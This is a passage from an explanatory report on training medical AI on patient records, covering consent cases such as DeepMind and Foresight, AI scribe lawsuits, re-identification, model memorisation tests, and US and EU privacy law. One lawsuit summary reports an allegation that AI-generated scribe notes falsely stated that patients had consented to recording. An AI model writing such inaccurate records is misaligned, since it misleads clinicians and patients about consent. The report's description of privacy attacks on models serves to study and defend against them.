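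Another objection is that future patients may not benefit most. A company might train a model on NHS records and charge the NHS for it, or sell it only to hospitals that can afford it. A duty to help the sick doesn't obviously include a duty to give a company free material. The objection is weaker if patients get the product cheaply, or if realistically nobody would build it otherwise.

Even a real duty doesn't always entitle others to enforce it. Mrs Dunn may have a duty to give to charity, but a charity can't take the money from her bank account. Governments do enforce some duties to contribute, such as paying tax, but parliaments set those in public, whereas many patients never learn that a developer has used their records. The argument therefore supports a public scheme with published rules and an opt-out more strongly than it supports a private deal between a hospital and a company.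 It also doesn't excuse anyone who breaks a promise about how they would use the data.

### The Royal Free, DeepMind and Prismall

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, access to the records of 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that used a standard NHS formula rather than machine learning to warn doctors about acute kidney injury. The agreement allowed broader uses than the public account suggested, and an academic report called the mistakes over transparency and oversight "inexcusable", according to The Verge.

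The trust relied on implied consent for direct care to share the records with DeepMind. When it first transferred them, DeepMind needed them to test the Streams app, which later helped doctors treat patients. The records included those of former patients who might never come back. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the health service on confidentiality, told the trust that implied consent was the wrong basis for testing.

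In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that the deal had "failed to comply with data protection law", according to The Verge's *Google's DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*. Patients wouldn't have reasonably expected their records to be used this way. The trust, not DeepMind, had to answer to the ICO, which didn't fine it but had it sign an undertaking to put things right. The case is a warning to hospitals that developing a product doesn't count as direct care just because the finished product will be used for direct care.

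Andrew Prismall, a former patient, then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. To sue for everyone, he had to show that they all had the same interest, so the courts considered only facts that were true of all of them. Some had made a brief visit for a minor problem, and some might have talked about it publicly. Such a person wouldn't have a realistic claim, so the claim failed for everyone, including people whose records were highly sensitive. Each patient could in theory sue alone, but few would risk the legal costs for a small award, so patients in cases like this depend mainly on the regulator.

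### Dinerstein v. Google

The University of Chicago's hospital shared several years of adult patients' records with Google, which wanted to build models to predict outcomes such as readmission. In return, the hospital received a licence to use the models. It had removed names from the records but left in dates and doctors' notes. Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed at the hospital twice in 2015, sued in 2019. He argued that the hospital had in effect sold his record despite promising not to, and that Google could identify him by matching the dates with location data from his phone.

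The trial court dismissed Dinerstein's case in 2020. In 2023 a federal appeals court also ruled against him, holding that he lacked standing to sue in federal court because a broken promise and the possibility of being identified weren't the kind of concrete injury required. The agreement barred Google from identifying patients, and Dinerstein didn't allege that it had tried.

The ruling means that an American patient may have no remedy in federal court for a breach of trust until something worse happens, such as a leak. It doesn't establish that the hospital kept its promises. Withholding a remedy until then is reasonable if confidentiality protects only against exposure. But if it also protects a patient's say over what others do with her secrets, she loses something when the hospital hands over her notes, even if no one works out whose they are.

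### NHS England's Foresight model

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at two London universities trained it on more than 10 billion events from about 57 million people, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. NHS England had removed direct identifiers, and the records and the model stayed inside its secure computer system. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but couldn't see the data. In Medical Device Network's *AI to forecast health interventions based on nationwide NHS data*, lead researcher Chris Tomlinson argued that data on this scale let the model represent minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out.

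The dispute was about what the data could be used for. Some of it came from family doctors, who had supplied it under a pandemic order that covered only Covid-19 purposes, as NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* confirms. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that they hadn't known NHS England was using this data to train an AI model. They asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. In June 2025 NHS England agreed to pause the work while its data protection officer carried out a review, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

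The project had been approved. *NHS: Databases* (Merron, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, explains that it fell under a research agreement from the pandemic and that every project needed the consent of a board that included an NHS representative. But the outside reviews it lists concerned the agreement as a whole, and the last took place in November 2022, while Foresight's data ran to December 2023.

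NHS England describes Foresight's aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic, which could count as a Covid purpose. That interpretation is generous, because a general model of 57 million people's illnesses has many other uses, and the researchers hoped to expand beyond Covid later. The secure system protected the records from outsiders, but the doctors objected to how people inside it were allowed to use them.

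The project was still paused when its researchers published a preprint in August 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the preprint contains no results from the secure system, because the team hadn't asked anyone to check results for release before the pause. medConfidential has campaigned against the project and complained to the ICO about it, so its harsher conclusions deserve some caution. But if this account is right, nobody outside the project can yet judge whether Foresight works.

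Cathie Sudlow, a co-author of the preprint, argued for wider access in evidence to a parliamentary committee, quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. She said that emergency access to linked records had brought clear benefits during Covid, and that similar access could do as much or more against heart disease, cancer and dementia. The campaigners reply that these are lasting problems, not emergencies. Dementia is a good reason to ask for new powers, but it doesn't change what doctors were told when they handed over the data.

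The government has since created a narrower route, which Gray (2026) describes in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*. Rules from February 2026 let NHS England share the Covid-era data for other health research if participants have given explicit consent, or if the study meets the legal conditions for research on people who lack capacity. UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England were seeking approval. Foresight couldn't use this route for the whole population because its researchers didn't ask the 57 million people for consent. Doctors' representatives feared that the change would erode patients' trust even with the consent requirement, according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*.

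### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note. The recording can contain far more than a doctor would write down, such as a remark about a daughter's divorce or the voice of a husband who came along.

With early versions of ambient transcription tools, a third-party company typically received the recording, and its staff checked the note. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies*, explain that newer versions skip this check and send the draft straight to the clinician. Nobody outside the hospital may be listening, but the company's computers still process the conversation. US health privacy law usually binds the company when it works for a hospital, but the law doesn't cover properly de-identified data, which the hospital could share with others. Recordings are hard to de-identify because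 a voice is hard to disguise. Keeping only a transcript avoids that problem, but then nobody can check a doubtful sentence against what the patient said.

Gerke and Simon think the ordinary US doctrine of informed consent probably doesn't require doctors to mention an AI scribe, because transcribing a conversation isn't a treatment. Recording laws matter more. Federal law generally allows a recording if one participant, such as the doctor, consents, unless the recording is made in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Some states, including California, generally require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

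Consent for one purpose may not cover another. In *US v. Hollern*, patients had signed forms that let a chiropractor record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretap law. Using consultations to train a company's next product is much less sinister, but a patient who agreed to a recording so that her doctor could write a note hasn't clearly agreed to that use either.

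Several patients in California have sued. One learned from his medical notes that a Sharp HealthCare clinic had recorded his July 2025 appointment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He filed a proposed class action in November 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) list the case as *Saucedo v. Sharp Healthcare*, along with *Stewart v. Kurien*, and describe a claim that AI-generated notes falsely stated that patients had agreed to be recorded. If that is true, the software may have added that statement because such notes often contain it.

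Other patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court on 8 April 2026, as TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports. They allege that staff recorded them without clear notice, using a scribe made by Abridge, whose product Sharp also used. eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that Abridge publishes a script clinicians can read out to get consent. It also describes the Sharp case as still open in spring 2026. The health systems may be able to show that patients agreed. But the claimants have an advantage over Dinerstein, because California's recording law lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss.

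Patients asked for consent may still feel pressured to give it. Gerke and Simon describe an invented patient, XY, who wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some symptoms. XY doesn't want this recorded, so XY refuses the scribe software on the consent form, which promises that refusing won't affect care. At the clinic, an assistant says that most patients agree. The doctor says she relies on the software and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in, and when the doctor later asks if there are any more questions, XY says no.

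The clinic has the patient's consent and an accurate note, but the doctor never hears about the drugs. She could have avoided this by turning off the software when the patient first refused and typing the note herself. A clinic that promises patients they can refuse the software has to give its doctors enough time to type notes themselves.

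## Anonymity: whether patient data can be made safe to share

Data that identify nobody usually fall outside consent requirements and privacy law. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, and US health privacy law doesn't cover records that meet its standard for de-identification. If a hospital could make Mrs Dunn's record anonymous, it could share the record with almost any developer without asking her. But the details that make her record useful can also identify her, even after the hospital has removed her name.

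### From identified to anonymous

The table shows four forms that information about Mrs Dunn could take.

| Form | Example | Who could tell that it concerns her |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | "Mrs Dunn, 63, lung cancer" | Anyone who reads it |
| Pseudonymous | "Patient 48213, 63, lung cancer" | Whoever holds the key that links codes to names, and perhaps others |
| De-identified | "Woman, 63, lung cancer", with her test results and dates | Perhaps somebody who already knows enough about her |
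| Anonymous | "212 women in their sixties had lung cancer" | Nobody, by any realistic means |

Companies often describe all but the first as "anonymised", which can mislead patients. "De-identified" is also ambiguous. In ordinary use it means only that direct identifiers, such as names, are gone, but in US law it means that the records meet one of two standards.

### The two US methods

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* calls them Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

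Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, full-face photographs and all dates more precise than a year. It may keep a patient's age up to 89, and the first three digits of the postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. JD Supra notes that parts of an identifier count too, so a dataset with patients' initials would fail. The records in the Dinerstein case would also fail, because they still had their dates. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify somebody.

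Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the methods and results, according to the rule as quoted by Mondaq. The rule sets no numerical threshold, so two experts could reach different conclusions about the same records. But this method can preserve information that a model needs. For example, an expert might let a hospital shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which keeps the intervals between her visits.

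Safe Harbor is easier to check, but its list of identifiers to remove doesn't include diagnoses, and a rare diagnosis can identify a patient almost as well as a name.

### One patient in 400,000

Suppose a hospital wants to share the records of 400,000 patients. It has removed their names, replaced each exact age with a five-year band, and replaced each address with one of 40 postcode areas. One patient is a 42-year-old woman with a disease that affects one person in 5,000.

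| What somebody knows about her | Matching records |
|---|---|
| She is a patient at the hospital | 400,000 |
| She is also aged 40 to 44 | 24,000 |
| She also lives in a particular postcode area | 600 |
| She also has the rare disease | 1 |

A colleague who knows these facts can find her record and read the rest of it, including a psychiatric admission she has never mentioned at work. The dataset should contain about 80 people with the disease, and if they are spread evenly across ages and areas, about 71 of them will be the only one in their group and can be identified the same way.

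The hospital could use ten-year age bands and merge the 40 areas into four. Each group would then contain about 12,000 people, and only about seven of the 80 patients would still be the only patient in their group. But a model could no longer learn much about how the disease varies with age or place. Larger groups also don't always protect privacy. If everybody in a group has the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that a patient belongs to the group learns her diagnosis without finding her record.

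Safe Harbor would allow this hospital to share more detail than it plans to. In a postcode area of just over 20,000 people, perhaps 240 are aged 42, and there is about a 95% chance that none of the others that age has the disease. If none does, her exact age, area and diagnosis would single her out there.

### The classic re-identification studies

In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data the state had released without names. She matched his birth date, sex and ZIP code to a voter list she had bought for $20. Sweeney later estimated that these three facts single out 87% of Americans, though Golle (2006) put the figure at 63%. Daniel Barth-Jones argued in 2012 that Weld was an unusually easy target because newspapers had reported his illness, and that the voter list alone couldn't prove that nobody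 else matched.

Safe Harbor would no longer permit the releases described in these studies, since it removes full birth dates and full postcodes. Removing those details would not address the risk that Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) found in film ratings that Netflix had published without names. They calculated that knowing eight of a customer's ratings and their approximate dates, even if two of the ratings were wrong, would single out 99% of the customers in the data. A long record of clinic visits and blood tests may be just as distinctive, although an outsider would usually find it harder to learn about someone's blood tests than about their taste in films.

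### The EU test

Under the GDPR, data are personal if they relate to someone whom a person or organisation could identify by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Identifying a patient means distinguishing her from other people so that somebody could treat her differently, even without learning her name. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of this must be insignificant, but it doesn't have to be zero.

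A hospital can ignore methods of identification that are impossible, that would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or that break a law people obey in practice. The EDPB gives less weight to a contract that forbids identification, because the parties can change or disregard it. It also cautions against assuming that nobody would want to identify a patient. A hospital may have to consider people such as neighbours, rogue employees and hackers. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, and recommends that organisations repeat their assessments from time to time.

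The draft offers three criteria for anonymity. No record should have a unique combination of details, nobody should be able to match a record to another dataset about the same person, and nobody should be able to use the data to infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that meet all three are anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the hospital has to investigate further. The record of the woman with the rare disease fails the first, so the hospital would have to ask who could realistically obtain the data and link it to her. If even one patient is identifiable, the GDPR covers the whole dataset unless the hospital handles that patient's record separately.

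This is more demanding than Safe Harbor, and a hospital can't satisfy it by working through a list. The uncertainty may discourage some harmless research. The final version could differ, since the public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments in pseudonymous form to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the people who wrote them. Some of those people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions.

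The CJEU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that replacing names with codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data may not be personal for that recipient. The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had collected and shared with Deloitte in coded form. The SRB's duty to inform the people who commented depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments. Because it could, it should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to a lower court.

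The ruling concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies it to the GDPR and uses a hospital as one of its examples. Suppose Mrs Dunn's hospital sends coded scans to an independent research institute, which decides for itself how to use them. The scans may be anonymous for the institute, but they remain personal data for the hospital, which must tell Mrs Dunn about the institute. If the hospital instead hires a software company to process the scans on its instructions, they are personal data for the company too, even if it never sees the key to the code, because otherwise a hospital could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing.

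This seems a sensible way to treat an institute that can't identify anybody. But it leaves Mrs Dunn with less control. The institute has no duty to her under the GDPR and can't tell which record is hers, so she can't have it deleted. Her protection also depends on circumstances that may change. If the institute is likely to pass the scans to somebody who could identify her, the scans become personal data again for both of them.

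### Proposed changes to the definition

The Digital Omnibus could change this part of the GDPR as well as Article 22. The Commission wants the definition of personal data to depend on whether a specific organisation could identify the person by means it is likely to use (Addleshaw Goddard). The EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the change because, although it sounds like the Court's ruling, they said it went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data (EDPB, *Digital Omnibus*). Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting Parliament's position, also opposes amending the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

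The member states chose a narrower approach. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that a compromise text of 3 September left the general definition of personal data unchanged but stated that pseudonymous data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position they agreed in October also keeps the definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. In December 2026 none of this was law, so hospitals still had to apply the existing definition as the Court interprets it.

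### How a model can leak

A developer could train a model on patients' records, delete the records and share only the model. That protects patients only if nobody can recover their information from it.

A model memorises when it retains details of particular patients as well as general patterns. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, give the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A good model should suggest tuberculosis if the patient has a cough and is losing weight. But if the model is given only high blood pressure and knee pain, and suggests tuberculosis because a similar patient in the training data had the disease, it reveals that patient's diagnosis.

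In another attack, called membership inference, the attacker tries only to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so unusually high confidence suggests that a record was included. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if a developer trained the model only on records from patients of an HIV clinic.

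The EDPB's third criterion also applies to models. A model isn't anonymous if someone can prompt it to produce new information about a particular patient that comes from her own data. A prediction about her that would have been the same without her record doesn't stop the model from being anonymous under this criterion.

### Tests on models trained on health records

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next events in a patient's history, after training it on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. In their main test, they removed a sensitive diagnosis from the start of a patient's record, gave the model what was left and had it generate many possible continuations. They flagged the patient if the sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

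| What the model received | Flagged for infectious disease | Flagged for substance abuse | Flagged for mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes in the record | 6 | 49 | 8 |
| First 50 codes in the record | 23 | 162 | 202 |

With 50 codes, 72% of the patients the model flagged for mental illness had such a diagnosis, but it flagged only 11% of the patients who had one. An attacker would therefore need to know a lot about someone already, and would usually learn nothing more.

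Some of the correct answers were ordinary medical reasoning. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell. A more worrying case was a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom 31% of continuations included alcohol abuse. But heavy drinkers fall more often, so this may also be a general pattern. A membership inference test found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others. The researchers still advise extra caution with patients who have rare diagnoses or are over 85, because they are easier to identify if data leaks.

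Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, tried to separate memorisation from medical reasoning by comparing a model's predictions for patients in its training data with those for other patients. They trained a model similar to GPT-2, an early language model, on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. Given 320 to 400 events from a patient's history, it predicted the next 100 only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately for training patients. In another test, they gave the model just enough of each depressed patient's history to be unique. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so the model was no more likely to reveal depression in patients whose records it was trained on.

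Stibbe and colleagues then trained a second model on the same records after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each. Medical knowledge can't help predict a random label, so the model could only do better than chance by memorizing records. Its AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others, a small but real sign that it had memorized individual records. A third model, deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients, scored 1.000 for those patients.

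The perfect score shows that the test can detect memorisation. It also suggests that a model trained on a few hundred people with a rare disease could memorise their data. The large model's low score is somewhat reassuring, but the model was still small by current standards, the attacks were fairly simple, and an average over thousands of patients could hide serious leakage about a few.

Models that learn from free text may be riskier, because a doctor's note can contain names and whole sentences that occur nowhere else. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that memorisation was common in language models adapted for medicine, including models trained on more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals.

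### Federated learning

In federated learning, patient records stay at the hospital. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's internal numbers to a coordinator, who combines them and returns an improved model for another round of training.

Training a shared model without pooling patient data loses little accuracy. Sheller and colleagues (2020) trained a model this way at ten institutions to outline brain tumours, and it achieved 99% of the quality of a model trained on pooled scans. Patients with rare diseases may benefit most, because no single hospital has enough of them. But coordinators usually weight each hospital by its number of patients, so the shared model may work poorly for a small hospital with unusual patients.

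Federated learning doesn't make patient data anonymous. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from the model updates a participant sends. The finished model can also memorise patient data, just as it could if the hospitals had pooled their records.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what comes out of a calculation. Let *M* be a procedure that includes some randomness, such as training a model, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes Mrs Dunn. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

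P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Adding or removing Mrs Dunn's record must not change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, so a smaller epsilon (ε) means more privacy. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her record is in the data. The table shows how sure, at most, the result could make him.

| Epsilon | Largest ratio (e^ε) | Attacker's greatest possible certainty |
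|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 99.97% |

Developers usually get this protection by capping each patient's influence on every training step and adding random noise. In practice they also accept a very small probability, called delta, that the privacy limit fails.

Noise distorts data on small groups more than data on large ones. With an epsilon of 0.5, the standard method changes a count by two on average. That hardly matters in a count of 5,000 patients with diabetes, but it is half the total in a count of four patients with a rare disease.

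Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) measured how differential privacy affected accuracy on 193,311 chest X-rays. The average AUROC fell from 0.90 without differential privacy to 0.87 with an epsilon of 7.89, and the loss was mostly similar across ages and sexes. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, got worse results from X-rays and intensive care records. Accuracy dropped steeply as privacy increased, and the largest demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on predictions. Neither result is much evidence of how differential privacy would affect accuracy for a disease with 80 patients.

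An epsilon near 8 guarantees very little, as the table shows, but real attackers rarely do as well as the worst case allows. Ziller and colleagues (2024) found that even far larger epsilons stopped attackers from reconstructing medical images, with negligible loss of accuracy. That protection may be enough for a hospital that mainly fears somebody recovering Mrs Dunn's X-ray, but it wouldn't be for an HIV clinic, whose patients need to hide that they were in the data.

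### Synthetic data

A hospital can also train a program to generate synthetic records of imaginary patients who resemble its real ones, and share those instead. Rankin and colleagues (2020) tried this with 19 health datasets. Of the models they trained on synthetic records, 92% were less accurate than models trained on the real ones. The difference was typically 6 to 19 percentage points, depending on the type of model, though generators have improved since.

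Unusual patients remain a problem even with better generators. Researchers can't use synthetic data to study people like the 42-year-old with the rare disease if the program leaves her out, but a close copy of her record would expose her. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) found that synthetic data from several methods either failed to protect outliers or lost much of their usefulness. The EDPB therefore applies the same criteria to synthetic data as to any other data.

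A hospital that wants a model to work for patients with rare diseases may therefore do better to admit that their records are identifiable and keep them inside a secure system like the one that held Foresight's data. It could also use differential privacy or federated learning, but the records would still be personal data, so the hospital would need a legal basis for using them.

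## National privacy law: how the rules differ for the same hospital model

Which lawful basis a hospital can use for identifiable records depends on the country. Suppose Mr Hale's hospital is tired of a sepsis alert that misfires after surgery and works with a developer to build a better one. The project has four steps:

1. The hospital trains a model on the records of 200,000 past patients.
2. It rents computing power from a cloud company abroad.
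3. It runs the model on new patients, and a doctor checks every alert.
4. It sends the alerts and outcomes to the developer, which wants to use them to improve a product it sells to other hospitals.

Using the model to treat patients is the easiest step to justify almost everywhere. The rules for the other three vary a good deal.

### The United States: HIPAA

HIPAA binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and their "business associates", the companies that handle records for them. According to the federal health department, HHS, a hospital may use identifiable records for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking patients. Running the sepsis model on Mr Hale is treatment. A patient can request limits on such uses, but the hospital generally doesn't have to agree.

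Training is harder to classify. Under the regulation's text in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, operations include quality improvement only if obtaining generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. A model that the hospital builds for its own wards fits this description better than one the developer plans to sell to 300 hospitals.

The hospital could instead treat the training as research. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) argues that systematic AI development can qualify, even if it is commercial and nobody publishes the results. Research normally requires each patient's written authorisation, but a review board can waive this. HHS's *Research* lists three conditions:

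- The project poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, with plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible.
- The researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver.
- They couldn't practicably do it without the identifiable records.

Contacting 200,000 past patients would be very difficult, so the second condition is probably easy to meet. The third is harder, because the board should refuse if de-identified records would be enough. A sepsis model depends on when each test took place, and the Safe Harbor method removes those dates. However, HIPAA allows a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates. The hospital can share one for research without authorisation or a waiver if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone.

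Patients may never find out about any of this. They can ask for a list of certain disclosures from the past six years, including research disclosures made under a waiver, but the list doesn't have to include disclosures of limited data sets.

### What an American developer may keep

The developer is a business associate while it works for the hospital, so it may use the records only as their contract allows. Removing identifiers is itself a use that the contract must permit, as HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information* explains. Once the developer has properly de-identified the records, HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with them. Mr Hale's control over the fourth step may therefore depend on whether the contract, which he will never see, permits de-identification.

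Without that sentence, the developer has fewer options. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article on medical AI and the law, warns that training a vendor's commercial model doesn't necessarily count as treatment, payment or operations. It suggests asking patients for authorisation, which it calls "hit-or-miss", or limiting the vendor to de-identified data. A business associate can also combine records from several hospitals on their behalf, but *Feeding the Machine* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that this permission is narrower than a general right to pool data. The firm's *Healthcare AI Deployment Compliance Through Contracting BAAs and Data Governance* (2026) advises that contracts should define who owns the data, how long the vendor keeps them and whether it may reuse them.

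### American records on foreign computers

HIPAA lets a hospital store records abroad if the cloud company signs a business associate agreement. HHS adds that the hospital must consider the risks of the location, such as frequent hacking or the difficulty of enforcing privacy protections there.

Some states are stricter. Since January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* has required hospitals to keep electronic health records physically in the United States or its territories. Florida has a similar law, according to National Law Review. Goodwin's *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools* (2025) notes that the Texas law leaves it unclear whether someone abroad may view records stored in Texas without copying them.

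The Texas law may also affect model training. It limits access to staff who need the records for treatment, payment or operations, and research isn't on that list. Read literally, the law could stop a Texas hospital from using a research waiver that HIPAA allows. It sets penalties of up to $250,000 per violation for knowingly using protected health information for financial gain.

A federal rule in force since April 2025 limits data transfers, for national security reasons, to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, and to people and companies with ties to them (University of Colorado Anschutz, *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*). The Department of Justice's *Data Security* compares the rule to export controls. It applies to health data on more than 10,000 Americans or genomic data on more than 100 (Constangy, *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data"*). It can apply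 even if the data meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026).

With 200,000 records, the hospital is well over the threshold. It could use an Irish cloud company, but it could use one under Chinese control only if it met strict federal security requirements. Selling the data to a Chinese company would be illegal.

### Consumer health chatbots

HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the information. It covers the scan report held by Mrs Dunn's hospital, but usually not a copy she uploads to a chatbot, because the chatbot company is neither her provider nor working for one. Glenn Cohen explains this gap in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026). The gap matters because about a quarter of Americans ask chatbots for medical advice.

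This gap matters more now that companies invite people to upload their whole medical records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a service that connects to users' health data and apps, with additional privacy protections. The service opened to American adults in July. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and can change its terms at any time (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026).

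Regulators can punish a company for breaking its promises. Moen (2026) describes in *ai therapy apps and your privacy* how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has acted against the online therapy company BetterHelp, the drug discount service GoodRx and the telehealth company Cerebral. BetterHelp had promised privacy but shared users' details with Facebook and others for advertising. The FTC also requires many health apps to tell users about breaches, including disclosures that users didn't authorise. But these rules mostly help after the information has got out.

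Washington State went further in 2023 with the My Health My Data Act, the first American privacy law aimed at health data outside HIPAA, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Companies need consent to collect health data beyond what a service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. People can have their data deleted and can sue over violations. Small companies are not exempt (Akin Gump's *Washington State Expands Privacy Protections for Health Data*). Connecticut and Nevada have also passed laws on health data outside HIPAA, but New York's governor vetoed a bill on it in December 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green.

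Utah restricts the sale and sharing of what people tell mental health chatbots. A Washington law on companion chatbots takes effect in January 2027. But the main duty described in Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) is to tell users they aren't talking to a human. In June 2026, members of Congress proposed a national ban on selling health data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*, 2026).

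Until Congress acts, Mrs Dunn's protection depends partly on where she lives. In the EU, the GDPR would cover her health data whether she gave it to her doctor or a chatbot, and the chatbot company would normally need her explicit consent to use it.

### The European Union: two legal grounds for one use

Under the GDPR, a hospital needs a lawful basis from Article 6 to use personal data, and it also needs an exception from Article 9 if the data concern health. To run the sepsis model, a public hospital can usually rely on its public task as the lawful basis and on the exception for medical care, but it must tell patients how it uses their data. The stricter rules on solely automated decisions don't apply because a doctor genuinely decides what to do about each alert.

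To train the model, the hospital would probably use the exception for scientific research. This exception requires safeguards and a basis in EU or national law, so the rules vary within the EU. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024, for example, lets hospitals use their own treatment records for research and quality assurance without consent, but generally doesn't let them pass the records to others. A hospital in another country may need approval from an ethics committee or consent from the patients.

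Patients have a right to object for reasons to do with their own situation, such as having a former spouse on the hospital's data team. The hospital must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue or the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. This right is weaker than an opt-out, which doesn't require a reason.

While the developer works only on the hospital's instructions, it can rely on the hospital's legal grounds. At the fourth step, when it uses the outcomes to improve its own product, it becomes a controller and needs its own grounds. It can't easily rely on medical care as a ground, since it isn't treating anyone. It would need explicit consent or a research law that covers its work, unless the hospital sends only anonymous results.

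The GDPR limits when the hospital can transfer records to a cloud company abroad. It allows transfers to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. For other countries, the hospital usually signs standard contract clauses and checks that local law won't undermine them. Letting an engineer in India view records on a server in Frankfurt also counts as a transfer.

The legal basis for transfers to the United States has been especially unstable. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. In 2023 the European Commission approved a third, the Data Privacy Framework, which covers American companies that sign up. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. A hospital that relies on the framework should have a plan for moving its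 data if this or a later challenge succeeds.

### The European Health Data Space

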